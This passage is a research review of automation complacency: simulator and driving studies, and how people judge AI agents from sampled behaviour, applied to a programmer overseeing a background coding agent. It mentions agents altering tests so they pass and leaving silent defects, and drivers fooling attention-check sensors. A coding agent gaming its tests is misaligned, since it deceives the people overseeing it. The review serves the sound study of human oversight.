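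The simulator operators' performance on their other tasks gives some reason to doubt that they were being sensible in this way. If the constant group had been neglecting the gauges in order to fly better, it should have done better than the variable group at tracking or fuel management. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in either, and there was none in the replication. In a further experiment with 40 students that Gawron describes, those who scored above the median on a complacency questionnaire were worse at both monitoring and tracking. They also tended to report more everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, so some of them may just have had more trouble concentrating.

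*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* answers the question more directly, by assigning a penalty based on how people divide their looks in this simulator. The best strategy was the same at every level of reliability, unlike in the programmer's case. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others by that standard, so Moray's objection is not a full defense of them. But they became more efficient with time, which is the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. These operators seem to have divided their attention badly at first and then partly corrected themselves, which their detection rates alone would not have shown.

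### From watching to working alongside

Some people in these experiments only watched the automation and others handled three tasks at once, but nobody switched from one to the other. Still, the gap between the two groups suggests what to expect when the programmer makes that switch. She was alert in the first three weeks partly because she had nothing else to do, and she can't count on staying as alert once she starts answering email while the agent works.

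This can also distort her estimate of the agent's reliability. Suppose it makes ten visible slips in each of two months. In the first month she only watches, and notices nine. In the second she works on something else with the window open, and notices three. The agent has not changed, but it seems to her three times as reliable, and she may decide to check it even less. The first month's count is better evidence of how often the agent slips, and she should be wary of revising it down because she noticed fewer slips while doing other work.

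When the agent runs entirely in the background, she has an advantage over the simulator operators. They had ten seconds to catch a fault before it disappeared, whereas a coding mistake usually stays in the files until someone fixes it. She therefore doesn't need to divide her attention while the agent runs. She can set aside time afterwards only for reviewing the work, which recovers some of the conditions under which people monitored well. She would lose that advantage if she read the results between two meetings. Occasionally doing a small repair entirely by hand might also help, as ten minutes of manual work did in Mouloua's experiment, though nobody in these studies tried it with code.

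We can learn little from the simulator about knowing *where* an agent fails, because its faults were spread evenly over the four gauges and even the most attentive operator had no pattern to learn. An agent's mistakes do have patterns, and these can change. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, people learned how reliable an automated aid was while classifying ships as their only task. The paper raises the possibility that busier operators stop tracking the aid's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it. If so, the programmer could keep using the estimate she formed in her third week long after a newer version had replaced that agent.

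## Spacecraft simulator operators who had seen the automation fail

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people supervise automation better after seeing it fail. Engineering students looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with software that diagnosed faults, and some saw the software make a mistake early on. The programmer's three weeks of watching may likewise have taught her different things depending on whether she saw the agent make a mistake.

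### A diagnosis to confirm or check

The simulation, called AutoCAMS, keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a cabin within set ranges. It runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A red alarm then normally comes on and an automated aid names the fault. With the most automated version of the aid, the operator only has to click to confirm the diagnosis, much like answering an approval prompt, and the aid does the rest.

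Operators can also check a diagnosis before they confirm it. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, so the researchers know exactly which ones each person opened. Each stays visible for ten seconds, and two to four are enough to verify most diagnoses. Meanwhile, operators have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random. If they order the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and they have to control the affected system by hand until they order the right one. A mistake therefore soon becomes obvious, unlike a silent defect in the shop's code.

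In all the experiments described here, the students first learned to diagnose faults without the aid. The experimenters also told them all that the aid could be wrong and that they should check its proposals.

### Eighteen correct diagnoses and a wrong one

That warning was not enough for many of the students in the first experiment reported by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Of the 56 students, 14 worked by hand throughout. The other 42 had an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of the students who followed the aid's mistake would probably have been right without it.

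The aid came in three versions. One only named the fault, another also listed what to do, and the third carried out the repair as well. The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 people who used the first version, seven of the 14 who used the second, and five of the 14 who used the third. With such small groups, the study could have missed a modest difference, but doing the repair themselves clearly did not make people immune to a wrong diagnosis. A programmer who types in an agent's suggested fix herself may be no more likely to notice that it is wrong than one who lets the agent apply it.

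Even so, the students with an aid made fewer mistakes overall. They diagnosed almost all of the 18 earlier faults correctly, while the students without one got about 91% right. Over all 19 faults, that comes to roughly 0.4 mistakes per person with the aid and 1.7 without it, so the experiment doesn't support refusing automated help. But nearly all the mistakes students made with the aid came when it was wrong, which is when the operator's check was supposed to help.

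### One early mistake

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested whether seeing the aid fail does more than a warning. Their 88 students spent about four hours learning to handle seven kinds of fault by hand, and had to pass a test on another day before they could take part. All of them then used the version of the aid that carries out the repair. Half of them got 5 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, which took about half an hour, and the other half got 20, which took two hours. Within each half, 22 students had also seen the aid misdiagnose the very first fault of the session. The number who followed the critical wrong diagnosis was:

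| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

If an early failure had no effect, a difference this large between the rows would arise less than 3% of the time by the test that Reichenbach and colleagues used, and just under 5% of the time by Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts. The result is more believable because it agrees with an earlier experiment by the same laboratory. In that experiment, according to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks.

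Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after twenty, which is not a significant difference. The psychologists had expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make people less careful. With so few errors, they could have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 percentage points fewer errors after twenty correct diagnoses to about 12 points more.

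It is also unclear how long the lesson of an early failure lasts. Most of the difference between the rows comes from the students who met the critical failure within half an hour, where the count was six against none. After twenty correct diagnoses, it was three against two. These groups are too small to show whether the protection had faded. The programmer would need it to last for weeks if the agent made a mistake in front of her in the first week and left a silent defect in the sixth. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years, which their experiments had to compress into a few hours.

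Two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure still followed the second wrong diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for information oneself. That is compatible with the Berlin result if "prevent" means "eliminate", because training can still make the error much rarer. Every student had received the warning, so we can't tell from these experiments how much it achieved. Error rates might have been even higher without it.

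### Trust recovered while checking stayed the same

Reichenbach and colleagues measured trust and checking separately in the two groups that worked for two hours. The students rated the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Trust was fairly high in both groups after the introductory practice, in which the aid had made no mistakes. Among students who saw no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped to slightly below its starting level when the aid failed.

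Students who saw the aid misdiagnose the first fault lost much of their trust at once, and five correct diagnoses did not restore it. Their trust recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. The estimate is rough because the last trust rating before the second failure came after 15.

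Students who had seen the early failure regained trust in the aid without checking it less. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the other students, and neither figure changed reliably over the two hours.

The alarm may largely explain why checking held up here but not in the flight simulator, where operators had to remember to look. On the simulated spacecraft, a red light showed the students when to check, and the aid waited for their answer before it repaired anything. An approval prompt also signals when to check and waits for an answer, but the students had to judge only about one diagnosis every six minutes. An agent may ask for permission far more often, and nobody in these experiments tested whether people would keep checking at that rate.

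### Three routes to the same error

A person can follow a wrong diagnosis because they did not check it fully, saw the contrary evidence but discounted it, or looked at the evidence without taking it in. Reichenbach and colleagues distinguished these causes by combining click records with a questionnaire. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The student then had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown.

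Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly say what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The fifth student could report that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

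The 56-student experiment suggests that people may fail to take in what they look at even more often. Eleven of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. They spent no longer on each one than they had when the aid was right, whereas the people who caught the mistake slowed down sharply. Reading more slowly would not necessarily help everyone catch more mistakes, because those who slowed down may have already noticed that something did not fit.

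Manzey and colleagues compare these errors to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking at. They doubt that the students interpreted the readings to fit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was unambiguous. But the three who misremembered the nitrogen flow all gave the value that the wrong diagnosis implied. These students may have expected a normal reading and so thought they saw one, or they may have accepted the diagnosis first and filled in the reading from memory when asked.

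The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the programmer's attention drifts during reviews, shorter ones might help. If the agent's account of its work shapes what she sees, she should run her own test and write down the result before reading the account. The students could not have done this, because the diagnosis appeared with the alarm.

In the 56-student experiment, people increasingly skipped readings that were useful but not strictly needed, which was sensible, and kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. However, they completed a smaller share of the necessary steps for the most complicated faults, which could be verified only by changing something in the system and seeing how it responded. Users of the most automated aid checked least thoroughly, tending to open the readings but not make the change. Similarly, a programmer might read the agent's changes to the refund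 code but not place a test order and refund it, even though only the refund would reveal the mistake.

Eleven students went wrong in the larger experiment. A record of what each student opened would have revealed a fault in only six of them, because the other five had opened everything they needed to. To measure the programmer's habit of checking, a researcher would therefore also have to ask her what she found, before she learns whether it was right.

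### Wary of the alarm but not of the diagnosis

The students who benefited from an early failure had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, and the later failure was also a wrong diagnosis. The aid can also fail to raise an alarm, and people may then make an omission error, which means failing to act because the automation gave no warning. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked whether experiencing missed alarms would also make people warier of wrong diagnoses.

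Twenty-four students took part, and the analysis covers 23 because one had not followed the instructions. For half of the students, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten faults during training. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so all of them would have learned about the missed alarms. The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

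Students who had experienced missed alarms in training learned to check the system even when no alarm was showing. They opened about 19 readings a minute in the quiet periods before faults, compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students with that training failed to catch it in time, compared with 80% of the others. By the second missed alarm the gap had almost closed, with 18% and 22% failing. The students who had only been warned apparently learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the others had from two in training.

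The same experience had no measurable effect on how they treated diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. By then, even those trained on a perfect aid had experienced two missed alarms, so the two groups' similar error rates are weak evidence about the effect of the training. It is more informative that most students followed the wrong diagnosis even though all of them had experienced missed alarms. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

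Bahner and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in the laboratory's earlier experiment. People who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often when there was no alarm. The researchers noticed this only when exploring the data afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had predicted. It also conflicts with a 1996 study by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, who found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. The Berlin experiment had about a dozen people in each group, too few to rule out a small spread of distrust.

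Bahner and colleagues regard this narrowness as partly a good thing. The students reduced their reliance only on the function that had failed, which Lee and See call specificity. A faulty alarm is poor evidence about the quality of diagnoses. But a function that someone has not yet seen fail may still be unreliable, and the students treated a few correct diagnoses as proof that the diagnostic function was reliable.

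### Which failures the programmer gets to see

A coding agent running in the background may report that everything went well, or it may report a problem, such as a test that won't pass, and suggest a cause. A programmer who has twice watched it attribute a bug to the wrong file will probably check its explanation the next time it reports a problem. The Berlin results give little reason to think that she will also look harder at the runs with no reported problems, where silent defects occur.

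Watching is also more likely to show her some kinds of failure than others. Suppose the agent runs a command in the wrong folder in 4% of runs and leaves out a necessary case, such as refunds, in 0.5%. Over sixty watched runs, she has a 91% chance of seeing at least one command in the wrong folder. There is only a 26% chance that any of those runs contains an omission, and she would still have to notice it. Her two hundred unattended runs would contain one omission on average, and she is likely to be less prepared for it than for a command in the wrong folder.

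A more reliable agent would give her fewer chances to see failures. If wrong folders also came up in only 0.5% of runs, she would have a 55% chance of seeing neither kind of failure in all sixty runs. If she saw neither, she would be in the same position as the students who had received only the warning.

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of each main function of an automated system. To apply this, the programmer could ask a colleague to hide several different faults among the finished runs she reviews, such as a missing refund case, a wrong explanation of a bug, or a test the agent changed to make it pass. She would need to find out which ones she missed, as the students did from the experimenter or from an alarm that stayed red. Her colleague would have a harder job than the psychologists, who built the simulator and knew everything that could go wrong in it.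 Someone first has to discover how a coding agent can fail, and an update can add new kinds of failure.

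## Drivers in their first weeks with partial automation

The Berlin experiments lasted a few hours, but the programmer's habits can change over weeks. Researchers have followed drivers on public roads for that long as they got used to partial automation. A car with this feature steers to stay in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. It can't handle many common situations, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself). Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but not steering, is Level 1.

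### Ten drivers and a borrowed Volvo

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for a month as if it were their own. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires the driver's hands on the wheel. Cameras recorded the drivers, and the researchers counted them as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. Drivers became more likely to disengage the longer they used Pilot Assist.

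The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS first announced that signs of disengagement had more than doubled over the month, and that drivers had become over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The researchers later found errors in how they had coded the video. A correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) raises the figures to more than 3 times and 17 times.

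Both multiples are uncertain. *Rinse and repeat*, a follow-up by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), reports the recoded data. The odds of distracting activity with Pilot Assist on were 3.3 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 11.2, so the rise could be due to chance. The figure of 17 compares hands-off driving under Pilot Assist with manual driving in the same fortnight, and its interval runs from 3.4 to 88. In the footage analysed from that fortnight, the ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about an hour and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes.

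### Nineteen more drivers

The follow-up added two more groups, making 29 drivers in all. Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the project. Group A (the original ten) drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both. The table shows the share of motorway driving time that each group spent on distracting activities, such as handling a phone, eating or adjusting the car's screen.

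| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because the system was new, although only the drop in tasks such as eating and grooming was statistically significant. By the second fortnight the extra care had gone, and group B was distracted far more with the system on than off. Similarly, how closely the programmer reads her agent's commands in the first week may not predict how closely she will read them in the third.

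Only part of the original result held up. Group B almost never took both hands off the wheel in either fortnight. Its drivers used electronics less over time with Pilot Assist on, and the whole increase in their distraction came from activities like eating and grooming. Group C's drivers were already distracted about a third of the time from the start, so their distraction didn't rise reliably.

Reagan and colleagues can't say why group C differed. The updates had made the lane-centring work more continuously and the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. The researchers had also changed their recruitment to favour frequent motorway drivers, and their training now emphasised the system's benefits, whereas earlier groups had heard more about its limits. The version published a year later, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino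 and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead people to relax sooner.

The hours in the table make that plausible. In the first two weeks, drivers in group C used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours, and drivers in group A for about ten minutes. Group C could have gone through the same careful phase in its first few trips, and a two-week average would have hidden it. But the change in training could also account for the difference, and nobody has separated the two effects. If exposure explains the difference, runs are a better unit than weeks for judging how far the programmer has relaxed, and at four a day they add up quickly.

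A group's average distraction can rise even if no driver becomes more distracted. All three groups used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight, and Reagan and colleagues think that some cautious drivers tried it and gave it up. Suppose five drivers are distracted for 5% of the time they use the system and five others for 25%, and all use it equally. The average is 15%. If the first five stop using it, the average rises to 25%, although the other five are no more distracted than before. A company that measures how well its staff review agents' work could be misled in the same way unless it follows the same people over time.

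Adaptive cruise control alone produced smaller and less consistent changes. That fits the explanation that complacency comes from competing demands on attention, since a driver who still has to steer can't look away for long. The programmer might keep her attention on a run by doing one necessary step herself, such as writing the test.

### Learning the rhythm of the warnings

Many cars have driver checks meant to stop the decline. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these checks during a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot used a sensor to detect turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, the screen showed a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver still did nothing, the car beeped, and eventually it slowed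 down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers set off 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, to about one every three miles, while the rate of warnings that went beyond the first stage fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned how the warnings worked and were using the gaps between them to do other things.

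Drivers' behaviour around the first warnings supports this. By week 4, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points, and the shares spent looking away from the road and doing unrelated things had each risen by 9. When warned, they still took just under three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they took their hands off again about a second sooner once the warning stopped. The researchers analysed only the warnings and the ten seconds on either side, so they can't say how distracted drivers were over a whole trip.

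Lockouts became rarer too, falling from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Twelve of the sixteen lockouts came from a single driver, so the trend is weak evidence about people in general. Still, the warnings clearly changed what people did. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

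The sensor was also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first warnings with clear enough video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. In 3% of all warnings, the driver satisfied the sensor with a knee or another part of the body.

Quick answers to approval prompts are just as ambiguous. A programmer who answers them faster each week might be getting better at judging commands, or she might only have learned which key dismisses the prompt.

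### Limits that drivers had only read about

The Volvo and Tesla trials recorded what drivers did but didn't establish what they believed about their cars. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems, psychologists at Chemnitz University of Technology, studied such beliefs in a simulator experiment published in 2013. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, covers the same experiment and a later one on the road.

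In the simulator, 51 people drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times over six weeks, with identical adaptive cruise control. Each had read one of three descriptions of the system: a correct one, one that left out the problems they would meet, or one that added problems that never occurred. They also worked on a visual side task throughout each drive, and Beggiato treated a slowdown on it as a sign that the driver expected trouble.

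Drivers with the correct description slowed down on the side task when a problem was likely. Those who had read nothing about the problems did so only after experiencing them once. The Berlin study lacked this comparison because every student had been told that the aid could be wrong. A warning can work, at least when it names the situations where the machine will fail. The programmer would learn much less from "the agent makes mistakes" than from "the agent guesses field names when it can't find the database schema".

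The descriptions also affected trust, which grew steadily among drivers who had read the correct one, even though they met the problems. Among drivers who met the same problems unprepared, trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover. Apparently, a failure that drivers expect confirms their understanding of the machine.

Drivers in the third group tended to forget the imaginary problems, and by the second drive they were already less alert to them. Because the problems did not exist in the simulator, forgetting them made the drivers' mental models more accurate.

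In the road study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Here too, limits that the drivers did not experience tended to disappear from their mental models. This is more worrying when the limits are those of an actual car, because a different road or a change in the weather could have exposed them the next day.

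Meanwhile, drivers' trust rose and then levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours behind the wheel. It followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice changes the result by the same proportion, so going from one drive to two has the same proportional effect as going from five to ten. A driver's trust could look settled while they were losing part of their knowledge.

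A study of fifteen people on one route can't establish how quickly or how much such knowledge fades, but the decline it found is still bad news for the programmer. Suppose she reads in her first week that coding agents sometimes alter a test to make it pass, then never sees it happen in sixty runs. By the fourth week, when she has stopped watching and most needs to check for altered tests, she may no longer think of them. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodically reminding drivers of a system's limits. Similarly, she could reread her list of known failures on the day she moves the agent to the background and after each update.

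In an emergency, knowing the system's limits may also matter more than how much drivers trust it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that users' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it had no effect.

### A habit without the knowledge behind it

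Drivers can use partial automation for a long time and still misunderstand behavior they could encounter on any trip. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Some of their cars keep helping to steer when the driver adjusts position within the lane, and others stop. Most respondents thought their own car kept helping, whether or not it did.

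Yet the difference seems to have affected their habits. The researchers showed the drivers videos of a risky situation, such as passing a trailer weaving in its lane. Owners of cars that keep helping were 40% to 48% less likely than the others to say they would leave their hands off the wheel. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people become reluctant to intervene if they have to switch the system back on every time.

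The survey compared owners of different makes, who may differ in other ways, and it recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. If Mueller is right, though, people can learn from using a tool when to step in, without noticing that they are learning it. A programmer whose agent loses its place whenever she interrupts it would learn to let doubtful commands through, and she might stay reluctant to interrupt when the agent runs in the background, without deciding to be less careful.

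### Google's commuters, and drivers asleep in 2026

In 2013, Google's self-driving car unit let a handful of employees with long commutes use its motorway driving system, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. They could take their hands off the wheel but had to agree to watch the road at all times. Google told them that cameras would record them and that anyone who broke the rules would lose the car.

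The cameras recorded people texting, putting on makeup, using a laptop and sleeping. Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reports that the cars were travelling at up to 56 miles an hour. A couple of days after the nap, Google's self-driving unit decided to work only on cars that need no human help. John Krafcik, who later ran the unit, renamed Waymo, explained that drivers find it hard to take over once "they have lost contextual awareness" (CleanTechnica, 2017).

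The company told this anecdote years later, to support the driverless cars it was developing. Krafcik didn't join until 2015, and the published accounts don't say how many employees slept or after how many trips. But some employees stopped watching within weeks, even though they had promised to pay attention and knew their employer was filming them. The programmer who promises to review every command is also unlikely to keep doing so for long.

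More recent evidence from the road supports this. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) conclude that drivers tend to shift their attention away from driving when partial automation is on. They also found that new users took longer than experienced users to complete tasks on the car's screen and instrument panel, but this may be only because experienced users knew where the buttons were.

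In the AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior*, drivers paid less attention to driving with automation on after six weeks of practice, at least on undemanding roads. But Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McDonnell, Simmons and others in which drivers who had practised for six weeks showed a higher mental workload with the automation than without it. Some drivers evidently keep working at supervision, especially on demanding roads.

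Automation has also taken over more of the driving for some people. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that the system is still Level 2, so the owner remains responsible for the whole trip. Fadilpasic's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (November 2026) reported dozens of dangerous cases in the United States and Canada. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many trips passed uneventfully.

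### The driver stays in the car

A distracted driver is still in the driver's seat, so she can look up within a second, hears the car's alarms, and will be in any crash. None of this applies to a programmer whose agent is working in the background. These studies therefore show how watching declines while it is still the person's job, but not what happens once it no longer is. To learn that, researchers would need to study something like owners who send their empty cars out on errands all day and inspect them for damage in the evening.

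The driving studies do bear on the three weeks before the switch, because the programmer may have stopped watching before she decided to. Suppose she read every command in the first week's twenty runs but only had the window open for the other forty. If she saw no failures and counted all sixty runs as clean, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate would be 5%. But for failures that only a careful reader would notice, she has just twenty clean runs, and the limit rises to about 14%. Over two hundred background runs, that would allow up to 28 failures on average instead of ten. Before relying on her record, she should check how many of the sixty runs she read.

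## Predicting what an AI will do from what it has been seen to do

Even if the programmer read every command in all sixty runs, she saw only a sample of what her agent does and has to predict the rest from it. Researchers have tested how well people make such predictions by showing them part of an AI's behaviour and asking about the part they didn't see. In some experiments, the researchers also chose which part to show.

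### Showing the moments that matter

Long stretches of an agent's work reveal little about it, like an hour of video from a self-driving car stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, described a program of the same name that picks out short clips of the moments when the choice of action matters most. It uses the agent's Q-values. A Q-value, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action:

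*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*).

A motorway exit is important because missing it can delay the car a lot, while a turn in a city is unimportant if the next turn gets the car there almost as soon.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) used a similar measure in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, but compared the best action with the average one. They called a situation critical if the difference exceeded a chosen threshold. The table applies both measures to invented values for the game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts.

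| Situation | Values of the four moves | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ghost nearby | 90, 89, 89, 88 | 2 | 1 |
| One move leads into a ghost | 90, 90, 90, −100 | 190 | 47.5 |
| Only one move leads to safety | 90, 20, 20, 20 | 70 | 52.5 |

The two measures differ on which of the last two situations matters more. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their formula may not suit agents with many possible actions, because the worst action may be one that the agent would never consider. A coding agent could delete the whole project at any moment, so almost every moment of its work would be important by their formula. Both measures also depend on the agent's estimates, and a poor agent may not recognise the situations that a person would worry about.

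Amir and Amir trained three versions of a Ms. Pac-Man player, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched clips of two players at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play for them. They earned ten cents each time they chose the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips of random moments, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips misled people most when they compared the best player with the worst, possibly because the best player took more risks early on. A programmer who watches only the first few minutes of each run sees the same kind of sample.

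In a second experiment, with 48 people, a version of the program that avoided near-identical clips made it easier to tell the two weakest players apart. Many people explained their choice by saying they had seen the worse player get caught by a ghost.

People's confidence did not reliably show whether they had chosen well. In one comparison in the first experiment, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips chose better than people who saw random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

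### Deciding when to take over

Huang and colleagues asked people when they would take control from an agent. Their 60 participants each judged two programs that steered a car along a simulated motorway. The programs crashed about equally often, the first once every 700 steps and the second once every 640, but the second had trained for less time and failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. Some participants saw ten critical moments from each program, others saw random moments, and others saw a minute of continuous driving. Only those who saw the critical moments were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse program.

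Because that result pools seven test scenes, it shows that people trusted the worse program less, but not that they identified the scenes it couldn't handle.

An earlier study by the same researchers, in which 72 people judged programs playing the video game Pong, shows how hard that can be. Some participants saw a program make the right move in situations like the two critical test scenes, yet almost half of them said they would take over in those scenes, where they had no need to. Seeing the program make a wrong move lowered trust sharply. Other participants saw a set of critical moments with one kind missing, which implied that the program did not treat those moments as critical. Their trust ratings did not fall, and they were only slightly more inclined to take over, a difference that could have been chance. The programmer has the same difficulty with the forgotten refund case.

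### Picking the better agent is not predicting its failures

The Ms. Pac-Man experiments measured whether people could rank two players. Amir and Amir did not test whether people could predict what a player would do, and left that to future work. Someone can be good at one of these tasks without being good at the other.

Suppose one coding agent fails on 20% of database tasks and 1% of page layouts, and a second fails on 1% of database tasks and 20% of layouts. If a programmer has equal numbers of both tasks, either agent would fail on 10.5% of them. But if she knows where each agent tends to fail, she can give the layouts to the first and the database tasks to the second, and only 1% will fail. Knowing which of two agents is more reliable overall wouldn't tell her which of its results to review.

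The choice of clips affects these two kinds of knowledge differently. Suppose 1% of the moments in an agent's work are critical, and the agent makes mistakes in 20% of those and 0.1% of the others, or about 0.3% overall. Someone who watches ten critical moments will see two mistakes on average and may think the agent is very unreliable. If they watch ten random moments instead, there is a 97% chance they will see no mistakes, and they may think the agent never makes mistakes. Watching critical moments teaches people more about where the agent fails, but they can't estimate how often it fails overall without knowing how rare critical moments are. Amir and Amir recommend giving viewers that information.

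Selected clips can also make an agent look better than it is. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the HIGHLIGHTS clips as representative of an agent's best performance. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that two agents of very different ability can look alike if they act similarly in the moments that both treat as important. Which clips are best also depends on the viewer. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025) point out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* that earlier methods ignore what people already believe about the agent. After seeing her agent guess a field name three times, the programmer would learn little from a fourth clip of it.

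### From one answer to the next

Most users of language models ask a few questions of their own, rather than watching clips chosen for them, and decide from the answers what else to use the model for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise in this way. They use the term "human generalisation function" for how someone's belief about how well a model will answer one question depends on how they saw it answer another.

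In an online survey, participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and reasoning puzzles.

Most randomly paired questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. Given one new pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did about 81% of the time, so people generalise in fairly regular ways. According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

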